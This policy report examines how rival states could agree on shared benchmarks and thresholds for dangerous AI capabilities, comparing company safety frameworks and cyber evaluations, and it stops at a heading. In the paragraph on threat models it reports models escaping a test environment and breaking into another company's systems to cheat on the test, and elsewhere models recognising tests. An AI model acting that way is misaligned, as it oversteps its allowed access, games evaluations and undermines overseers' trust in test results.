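# Shared benchmarks for dangerous AI capabilities: how rival states could agree on what to measure and where to draw the line

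## What is a shared benchmark for a dangerous AI capability?

A shared benchmark for a dangerous AI capability is a test that several governments agree to run in the same way to decide whether an AI model can do something that would make serious harm easier. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use benchmarks to compare models at mathematics or coding. For dangerous capabilities, governments also want a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a stated response follows, such as tighter access or a halt to release. Many tests for dangerous capabilities exist, but rival states have no common one.

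### From a harm to a response

A score by itself gives an official no reason to act. Seven things have to be in place first, and for a shared benchmark they have to be in place in at least two capitals:

1. a harm that the governments want to prevent;
2. a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help;
3. the ability that matters in that threat model;
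4. tasks that stand in for the ability;
5. a score;
6. a line on the score;
7. a response when a model crosses the line.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) lays out a similar path for risk analysts. It is meant to end in checkable claims, such as that if a model scores above a given level on a benchmark, analysts can be 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion.

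A cyber example, in which the harm is economic damage from cyberattacks, shows how the chain works and where it can fail. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Two rival governments could probably agree that they want less of this damage.

A shared benchmark also needs a threat model. Suppose one government worries that a gang of middling criminals will break into a company's network and take it over, using an AI model to do the work of experts the gang could not hire. Suppose the other worries mainly about its rival's intelligence service. That service already employs experts, so a model that automates an ordinary break-in adds little to what it can do, while a model that finds unknown flaws in software adds more. The two governments therefore want different tests, even though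 they agree on the harm. Anterola and colleagues propose tracking these abilities separately, partly because models improve at them at different rates.

Suppose the governments settle on the criminal gang. The ability that matters is then whether a model can carry out a whole break-in without human help. Nobody can test this on real companies, so the tasks have to stand in for a real attack. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a cyber range for this purpose called "The Last Ones", a simulated computer network that a model tries to attack. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the work at roughly 20 hours for a human expert. Shorter puzzles are cheaper to run, but UK AISI warns that even expert-level ones test skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps together.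 Some puzzles have also become too easy. Anterola and colleagues reject one popular set, Cybench, because models already solve about 93% of it.

Even the range doesn't fully match its threat model. The closest criminal scenario that Anterola and colleagues could find ends in ransomware, while the range ends in control of the network. Evaluators call this a question of construct validity, which is whether the tasks measure the ability they are supposed to measure.

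The score is the number of complete takeovers in ten attempts. Earlier models scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored two and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored six; both were released in April 2026. An earlier report gave Mythos Preview three out of ten, but with so few attempts, chance alone could explain the difference.

Results also depend on test conditions. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on the range by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Setting the budget is part of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, time and computing budget to get a model to show its full ability. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which good elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold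 increase in training compute. If two states ran identical tasks on an identical model, the state that put less effort into elicitation would therefore make the model look safer.

Anterola and colleagues propose drawing the line at any rate of complete takeovers that a tester can distinguish from zero, the lowest threshold possible. No model had managed a takeover before 2026, and they argue that "more than none" is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%, which somebody would have to defend. To guard against flukes, they calculate a statistical range for the true success rate (the Clopper–Pearson interval) and require its lower end to exceed zero. It does so as soon as a model succeeds once, so the rule amounts to "at least one success", and the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that truly succeeds one time in twenty has a 40% chance of crossing the line in ten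 attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. The proposal requires testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, and two states would have to fix the same number.

Rival states would also have to agree on what kind of line it is. A red line is a threshold that a model must not cross, or one that obliges the developer to stop development or deployment if the model crosses it. A yellow line is a lower threshold that gives early warning. Two governments could agree that a model completed six takeovers out of ten, but one could treat that result as crossing a yellow line and the other as crossing a red line.

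The response in this example is stronger safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can obtain from a model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can manage this. It hardly works for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. UK AISI found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by only four to seven months. A rule that makes one country's companies tighten their filters may therefore prevent another country's companies from publishing their models at all. For that reason alone, two states could agree on the first six steps and disagree on the seventh.

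Governments have made the most progress in the middle of the chain. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives common guidance on choosing tasks, eliciting a model's abilities and scoring the results. It comes from the testing bodies of ten governments, including those of the United States and the United Kingdom but not China's. It explicitly excludes how to interpret the results, and therefore where to draw the line.

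### Why a high score is not the same as a likely harm

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A benchmark measures neither directly. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, put the distinction well: model capabilities are sources of risk, "not risks in themselves". The expected-harm formula that Anterola and colleagues use for each type of attack makes the gap visible:

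expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage each success does. A score on a cyber range mainly helps estimate P, and only roughly, because UK AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Defences can change P a great deal. For an attack that must pass through several phases, P is the product of the chances of getting through each one. If there are five phases, each with an 80% chance of success, the attack succeeds about one time in three. Adding an obstacle that stops nine attempts in ten reduces that to about one time in thirty, even though the model's score stays the same.

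Access matters just as much. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor for how a company releases its model, with open public access set at 1, restricted access below that, and open weights potentially above it. By their illustrative figures, the developer of a model that can complete the range would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm under $1 billion a year. The exact percentage deserves little weight, since they chose many of the inputs themselves. But a model that is tolerable under restricted access can plainly become intolerable if anyone can download it, even though its score is the same.

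Some harms also need things that no model can supply. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares causing harm to climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which the harm becomes feasible. An AI model can add rungs such as knowledge or code, but the actor must still find the materials, equipment, money and practical skill. In one biology study, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan compared with people who had only the internet. That is evidence of uplift, which means how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they had before. But in another trial, with 153 participants, access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed multistage biology work in a laboratory.

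In most threat models, somebody wants to cause the harm, and the number of such people limits N. That assumption now looks less safe. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber tests had escaped their isolated environment and, though nobody had asked them to, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

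A low score does not prove that a model is harmless either, because testers may have failed to draw out its full abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. It calls the general failure of benchmark results alone to reliably predict real-world risk an "evaluation gap".

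### Four things a limit can attach to

Scores predict harm only loosely, so governments might consider limiting something other than capability. They have three alternatives, each with its own problems.

A compute threshold limits the number of calculations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The main strength of such a limit is that officials can apply it before a model exists. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) bases a scheme of international restraint on it, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and most of those chips are in relatively few data centres, where inspectors could monitor them.

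A compute limit weakens over time because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year, so a tenfold margin of safety lasts about two years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest. Some dangerous systems also never come near the limit. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points to the small models that Ukraine's military runs on modest hardware, which are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models.

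A capability limit is based on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer trained it. Evaluators can check whether a model exceeds the limit before anyone gets hurt. But a model that is able to cause harm may never do so, and the test results depend on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities.

Rules can also restrict how AI is used. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain applications, and states could similarly forbid particular roles for AI in military command. A limit on use can cover the small battlefield systems that a compute threshold misses, while still allowing a dual-use model to be used for medicine or software repair. But as Gupta and Reddie observe, intent and deployment are hard to measure, and harder still inside a rival's armed forces.

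Finally, a limit can apply to the outcome itself. US aviation rules allow the kind of failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. California's law on frontier AI takes a step in this direction by defining a catastrophe by its results: over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion. An outcome limit applies directly to the harm people care about, and it can put cyber and biological risks in the same units. But outcomes are hard to estimate. Even the current cost of cybercrime, leaving aside how much AI adds to it, has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

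The same model can pass or fail depending on which of these limits is used. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could meet OpenAI's cyber threshold, which concerns capability, without triggering Google DeepMind's, which concerns added harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest using compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look, using estimates of harm to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on those thresholds. They reason that capability is a worse guide than risk, but testers can measure it far more reliably. That still seems the best case for putting a capability test at the centre of an agreement, provided that nobody mistakes the score for a forecast of harm.

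### What rival states would get from a common test

The smallest benefit of a shared benchmark is a shared warning. If two governments had both been running the same cyber range in April 2026, each would have seen in its own tests the number of complete takeovers rise from zero to two and then higher. Neither would have had to trust the other's report or wonder whether the alarm was a bargaining tactic.

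A common test would also make rules comparable. Anterola and colleagues describe what happens among companies when each sets its own threshold with its own private test. A firm with a lax threshold can claim much the same level of safety as a firm with a strict one, which puts pressure on the strict firm to loosen its own. States face similar pressure, and military rivalry adds to it. The paper proposes a common minimum standard and a common way of measuring it, which leaves anyone free to be stricter.

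Finally, a shared benchmark gives states something to verify. Barnett argues that a state which slows its own AI development risks falling behind, so lasting restraint of almost any kind needs mutual assurance. If states promise not to release any model that completes a named range within a stated budget and number of attempts, an inspector can repeat the test, whereas a promise not to release "dangerous" models specifies nothing to test. The inspector also needs access to the model and some assurance that it is the one the other side will actually use.

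## How do existing rules and company policies define a dangerous capability?

Most existing definitions of a dangerous capability are single sentences, and few name a test that an inspector could repeat. AI companies began publishing theirs in late 2023, and governments have since added laws and guidance. A typical definition describes a model that "significantly" helps someone make a weapon. Similarly worded definitions can differ on everything a tester needs to know to apply them: whom the model helps, what that person could have done without it, how much help counts, how bad the harm must be, and whether the company's safeguards are on during the test.

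### Whose ability, and by how much

Companies agree most about biology. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, compares the policies of six member companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It finds that they use slight variations of one threshold, which it calls "non-expert uplift". A model meets this threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with what they could do using other resources available to them. Several companies also watch for help to trained scientists or state programmes, but there is no consensus on this.

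The table compares the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised April 2026). The last row comes from the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

| Definition | Whose ability rises | Compared with | How much | Resulting harm |
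|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | "Significantly help" | A chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | The model replaces a world-leading specialist | Consequences at least as bad as COVID-19 |
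| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance | A known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model itself when connected to equipment | Not stated | "Enable", or do the full job without human help | A highly dangerous novel threat; for the model working alone, also a regulated one |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Not stated | Enough to pose a material risk of attack | "Severe" harm |
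| EU Code | Malicious actors in general | Not stated | "Significantly" lower barriers or greater impact | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident |

Companies define "novice" differently. OpenAI uses the word for someone who already has some relevant technical training. Microsoft, in the wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025, would call a person with a science education "medium-skilled" and has a separate category for the low-skilled. A test that recruits biology graduates therefore measures uplift to novices under OpenAI's definition, but uplift to medium-skilled people under Microsoft's.

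Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the most concrete of the six. In March 2025 the corresponding threshold covered a model that could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state programme, and the company has since rewritten it more than once. Under the current version, a model crosses the line if it lets a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes take a weapon from design to deployment. Without the model, the team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This suggests an experiment in which a tester uses harmless stand-in tasks to compare a team that has the model with a team that has the specialist.

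The words "significant", "meaningful" and "material" do not suggest any such experiment. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to judge for themselves how much uplift is too much, and that this makes results hard to compare across organisations. It also advises developers to consider several kinds of evidence together, from scientific reasoning to autonomous laboratory research, rather than rely on any single evaluation. Nobody yet knows which combination would show that a model has crossed the line. The advice is sensible for one company making its own decision, but two governments following it could weigh the same evidence differently.

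### Compared with what

Uplift is measured against a baseline, so its size depends on the baseline chosen. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic assumed the attacker had 2023-level online resources, funding and up to a year to work. Its current threshold for known weapons has no stated baseline. Amazon, in its 2025 wording, compares its models with the research and tools currently available to the public, and Microsoft includes open-weight models in its baseline.

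The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) compares the case for fixed and moving baselines. A fixed baseline keeps the standard steady but ignores how the world has changed. If a free model already gives novices the same help, a careful company that holds back its own may lose customers without making anyone safer. A moving baseline avoids this problem but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a company acts only when its model raises novices' success rate by five percentage points over the best available tool. Ten successive models that each add two points would never trigger the rule, even though together they add twenty.

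OpenAI measures capability against a fixed 2021 baseline, but it may relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparable model without similar protection. To do so, it must confirm that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

Rival states could also easily exploit a moving baseline. The Forum warns that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. A government could do the same on purpose, or fail to prevent it. Once one country's companies had published a capable open-weight model, every later model in both countries would show less uplift over the new baseline. A shared benchmark would be safer with a baseline fixed at a specific date and a schedule for reviewing it.

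### How bad, and with which safeguards

Companies and governments also use "severe" and "catastrophic" for harms of very different sizes. OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under the UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites for comparison, an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. California's threshold is far lower, at 50 casualties or $1 billion. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and hurt nobody would count as catastrophic in California but fall far short of OpenAI's definition. Anthropic declines to use a figure and takes "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

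Whether safeguards are on or off during testing matters at least as much, because a model that refuses every dangerous request can look harmless even if it has the underlying ability. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, define Google DeepMind's critical levels as those at which a model may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures". Most companies first measure the raw ability and, if it crosses a threshold, ask whether safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. Meta's 2025 framework mixes these two steps because its risk levels depend partly on the planned release, so the same model could be rated as lower risk if it ran only on the company's own servers than if it were released for download.

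An international test would have to be run with safeguards off, or at least reduced and documented. Otherwise a state could pass by adding a filter and later removing it. The public version of a model would be of little use to an inspector. The cyber results OpenAI published for its Astra model in September 2026 came from a special access programme for defenders, because the ordinary version has stricter limits.

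### Cyber thresholds describe the target

Cyber thresholds describe what a model can attack and how much of the work it does alone. They seldom mention a novice or a baseline year. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches the Critical level if it either finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turns them into working attacks without human intervention, or devises and carries out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

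Testers could interpret these phrases differently. A model that completes "The Last Ones" has automated an attack on a simulated company network, which seems to meet the High level. But the network has no active defenders, and experts could disagree about whether its machines are "reasonably hardened".

Google DeepMind's wording has moved away from numbers. The February 2025 edition of its framework described a model that cut the cost or resources needed for a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. The September 2025 edition replaced this with a model that provides enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale". The newer wording is closer to what people care about, but it is harder to measure than a tenfold fall in cost because it requires estimating how many attacks would follow and how much damage they would do.

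Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no separate cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover known chemical or biological weapons, novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The omission is striking because Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview, which did very well on UK AISI's cyber range. Anthropic says the policy focuses on the most severe harms and that its other policies cover the rest. Still, two leading US companies disagree on whether cyber capability needs its own threshold, so it would not be surprising if the US and Chinese governments disagreed too.

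OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra shows how a company applies such a sentence. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It reached a firm conclusion 25 days later. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws. The company worried that details of those flaws had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. Human experts then watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks.

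OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The decision looks reasonable, but it was a judgement. The framework does not tie Critical to any score, and the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the expert tests that OpenAI described cover a browser and an operating system. A less cautious company could have read the same threshold and asked for more evidence.

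OpenAI also had to interpret how the framework required it to respond. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. After August 7, the company paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls. It released the model on September 3, judging that the safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In this report's terms, Critical works as a red line that a developer may cross once it has built enough protection. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to revise the framework, so this wording may change.

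### One invented model under four definitions

A hypothetical example shows how much the biological definitions can differ. Suppose testers recruit people with an undergraduate science degree and give them a harmless laboratory task that stands in for the difficult part of making a known weapon. With the tools of 2021, 10% of them succeed. With the best free tools available today, 16% do, and with the new model, 20% do. The model therefore gives novices moderate help. Experts do equally well with and without it.

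Under OpenAI's framework, the model probably reaches High because the success rate has doubled relative to 2021, the relevant baseline. It is far below Critical, which requires a model to help an expert or do the whole job itself.

The model might or might not cross Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. The company would have to decide whether the help is "significant" without a stated baseline, and the threshold covers deploying a weapon as well as making one, but this test doesn't measure deployment. The model doesn't cross the threshold for novel weapons, because a team of trained scientists gains nothing from it.

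Amazon's 2025 wording fairly clearly excludes a model that adds four successes per hundred attempts when four in five attempts still fail. It requires expert-level instruction that enables a non-expert to "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, with material uplift over what is already public. That gain is small, and a method that fails that often isn't reliable.

Microsoft's 2025 wording produces the oddest result. Its Medium level covers help to experts, so the model doesn't reach it. Its High level includes meaningful uplift to a person with a science education, so the model might reach that level if four percentage points count as meaningful. If the testers had recruited people with no scientific training, High would not apply either. Only the Critical level covers help to low-skilled people, so moderate help to them is either Critical or falls under no level.

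The verdicts range from "no" to "probably High", even though the data are the same. Better testing would not resolve these differences, because the companies are asking different questions.

### What European and Chinese frameworks add

The EU Code requires signatories to assess four risks, including chemical and biological weapons and large-scale cyber offence. For each one, a company must define its own measurable tiers of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and at least one tier must lie beyond the model's present ability. This makes companies think about the next threshold before they reach it, but it doesn't make one company's tiers comparable with another's. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its existing practices align with the Code and with California's law.

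The closest Chinese counterpart to the company policies is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Its yellow and red lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may deploy a green model with routine monitoring. They must strengthen safeguards and control access for a yellow model, and suspend development or deployment for a red one. When the laboratory applied the scheme to leading models in 2025, none crossed a red line.

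The Shanghai framework classifies a model by considering three things together: the deployment environment (where the model runs and what it can reach), the threat source (whoever or whatever might cause the harm, such as a criminal or the model itself) and the enabling capability (what the model contributes). This describes risk more fully than most American thresholds do, and it makes explicit the difference between a model's score and the harm it is likely to cause. It also makes a shared verdict harder, because two governments could agree on the capability but disagree about who might use it. A joint test would do better to cover only the enabling capability and leave each government to assess the deployment environment and threat source.

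In April 2026, Google DeepMind adopted something resembling a yellow line when it added "tracked capability levels" below its critical ones. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons describe nearly the same abilities in the same people, and differ in whether the harm would be "significant" or "severe". Negotiators should not treat the lower level as equivalent to a yellow line in the Shanghai sense, because it marks a smaller disaster rather than an earlier point on the way to the same one.

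China's official guidance is broader. In 2025, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It warns that extremists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons, and that AI makes cyberattacks easier to carry out. It grades risk by where a system operates, how capable it is and how widely people use it, but it sets no capability threshold for weapons or cyberattacks that a tester could apply directly. The Shanghai framework is more useful for that purpose, though it lacks the committee's official standing.

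California's law uses a phrase that most company policies lack. It lists, as one route to catastrophe, a model that provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon of mass destruction. This standard depends on the quality of the help, regardless of who receives it. A tester could compare a model's advice with a specialist's without recruiting any novices, which would be cheaper than an uplift study. But excellent advice may still not get a beginner through the laboratory work.

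### Numbers are rare

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost no policy stated a quantitative risk tolerance, which is a limit on the probability and size of harm that the company will accept.

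The percentages need some care because the authors work at SaferAI, a non-profit that favours quantitative risk management, and a company that considers such numbers falsely precise will score badly on quantitative criteria. Several companies have also revised their policies since. But the finding that numbers are missing doesn't depend on the scoring, and the current policies support it. The figures in their biological and cyber sections describe the size of the harm, the date of the baseline or the team that receives help. No Anthropic or OpenAI threshold in these areas includes a benchmark score or a probability.

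Both companies do use numbers in their thresholds for AI research itself. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes achieving a generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic looks for a doubling of the rate of progress, or for models that could replace its whole research staff at no more than five times the cost. A company can observe these things internally, unlike the number of amateurs who would succeed in making a weapon. Even so, Anthropic revised its definition of this threshold twice in 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

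In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the prespecified evaluations in its policy with a general argument that a model is far enough from the threshold, because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. In its current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It recommends that countries harmonise their rules, "including standards of evidence", to avoid a race to the bottom. A shared benchmark would be one such standard, though Anthropic's experience suggests that it would need frequent replacement.

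Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) defines a tripwire as an ability that would call for strong protective measures as soon as a model had it. In biology, he proposes one tripwire for advising a non-expert on how to produce and release a catastrophically damaging weapon, and another for helping a moderately resourced state programme to build far more damaging ones. In cyber, he proposes one for dramatically improving such a state's operations, and another for dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable unknown flaws.

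These tripwires are clearer than most company thresholds about who benefits, but no clearer about how much help counts as dangerous, since "dramatic" is as vague as "significant". The tripwires that concern state programmes would be awkward for rival states to share, because measuring them properly requires knowing what a programme can already do, which governments keep secret. The non-expert tripwire avoids this difficulty, and neither side gains anything if amateurs can make biological weapons. Some version of non-expert uplift therefore looks like the easiest existing definition for rival states to start with.

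### Compute markers in law

Lawmakers who set a numerical threshold have mostly based it on training compute. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. So did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report such models to the government until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it if the model's capabilities warrant it.

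The law uses these figures to identify the largest developers, who must then test their models or disclose how they manage risk. The figures work reasonably well for this purpose with general-purpose models. However, none of them marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous, and they don't account for changes after training, such as a larger token budget.

Compute thresholds miss specialised models almost entirely. ESM3, a biological design tool that generates new proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a hundredth of the Californian threshold and a tenth of the European one. A model that learns only from protein sequences doesn't need to learn law, poetry and programming, so it can become very good at its one subject with far less computation. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compute threshold measures only processing power, not whether the model can do anything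 relevant to biological weapons.

To close this gap, Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. ESM3 was trained with about ten times that much compute. The lower threshold ended with the rest of the order, and California's law has no equivalent. Even while it was in force, it could only identify large biological models, and finding out whether one could help make a weapon would still have required a test.

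## How is autonomous cyber capability measured?

Cyber is the easiest of the three areas to test in a repeatable way. Evaluators can build a computer network, have a model attack it, and use a program to check whether the attack worked. They mainly use short security puzzles, tasks in which the model builds an attack on a known software flaw, and cyber ranges, where it must carry out an attack from start to finish. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, so the choice of test partly determines which models look dangerous.

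### Security puzzles

In a "capture the flag" puzzle, the model must find and use a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. UK AISI sorts its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. The easiest suit someone with a technical job and little security knowledge, while the hardest, the expert puzzles, usually require ten or more years of security experience. No model could complete an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

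UK AISI also uses puzzles to track progress over time. It estimates how long each puzzle would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then nearly reached the limit of what the puzzles can measure. Only six puzzles take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

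It did so within a limit of 2.5 million tokens per puzzle, which UK AISI deliberately keeps low so that it can compare new models with old ones. A fixed, low limit works for tracking trends, but setting a threshold would also require testing at a second, much higher limit.

Puzzles also test skills in isolation, so a model never has to follow a plan for hours or recover from an early mistake. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the American research organisation RAND, suggests that puzzles may be approaching saturation, the point at which the best models score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. RAND wants evaluators to move on to environments with active defenders.

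### Exploits, scored by stage

An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make software do something its owner has not authorised. Many tests of exploit-building record only success or failure, and some count a crash as success, although crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work into 16 milestones in five tiers. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable software and the patch that fixed it, and has 300 rounds of thinking and acting to build an exploit.

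The lowest tier is reaching the faulty code, and the highest includes arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run code of their choosing on the target. A program checks each milestone using values that change from run to run, so a model gets no credit for merely claiming success. The table shows for how many of the 41 flaws each model reached a given stage in at least one of three attempts.

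| Model | Triggers the flaw | Gains limited control inside V8's protective barrier | Gets past the barrier | Executes arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test that recorded only full success would give the bottom four models a zero. Scoring by stage separates them and lets governments set a yellow line. For instance, they could treat getting past the barrier as the warning and arbitrary code execution as the limit.

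*ExploitGym* (2026) takes the all-or-nothing approach, with 898 flaws in a much wider range of software. A model must execute code and retrieve a flag, and an AI judge must then agree that the model used the intended flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks under that rule but captured 226 flags in all. The judge's rule makes sense for comparing models on the same problem, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw let them in, so the higher figure seems the better guide for a red line.

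Scores on both benchmarks depend on the set-up. ExploitGym's standard limit is two hours, and Lee and Brumley note that some models get through about eight times as many rounds as others in that time. A state with slower servers would make the same model look safer. Lee and Brumley therefore count rounds instead of time, but other choices also affect scores. When they added automatic prompts to keep going, GPT-5.5 gained limited control on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. GPT-5.5 also achieved arbitrary code execution once, when they ran it with OpenAI's own software tools.

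Neither benchmark covers a complete attack, because the testers supply the flaw and the model doesn't have to do anything with the access it gains. Published flaws may also appear in the model's training data, which is why OpenAI doubted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task on which the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to get in. On OpenAI's replacement set of newer flaws, however, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, so its ability was real even if the perfect score exaggerated it. A shared benchmark would need a steady supply of new flaws, and the partners would have to keep them out of their own companies' training data.

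### Whole attacks on a simulated network

Ranges such as "The Last Ones" test whether a model can string many different actions together, which puzzles and exploit tasks don't. Evaluators can count complete takeovers or record how many of the 32 steps a model finishes. The step count gives partial credit, but it doesn't show why a model stopped. UK AISI cautions that the model may have lacked a particular security skill or been unable to sustain a long plan.

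UK AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested couldn't complete it, but the model got stuck in the office-network part, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. A later version completed the range in three out of ten attempts.

Both ranges lack active defenders. They also start after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network, and contain a route to takeover that the designers deliberately included. Success is good evidence that a model can attack small, poorly defended organisations, but much weaker evidence that it can attack a bank or a defence ministry.

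### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

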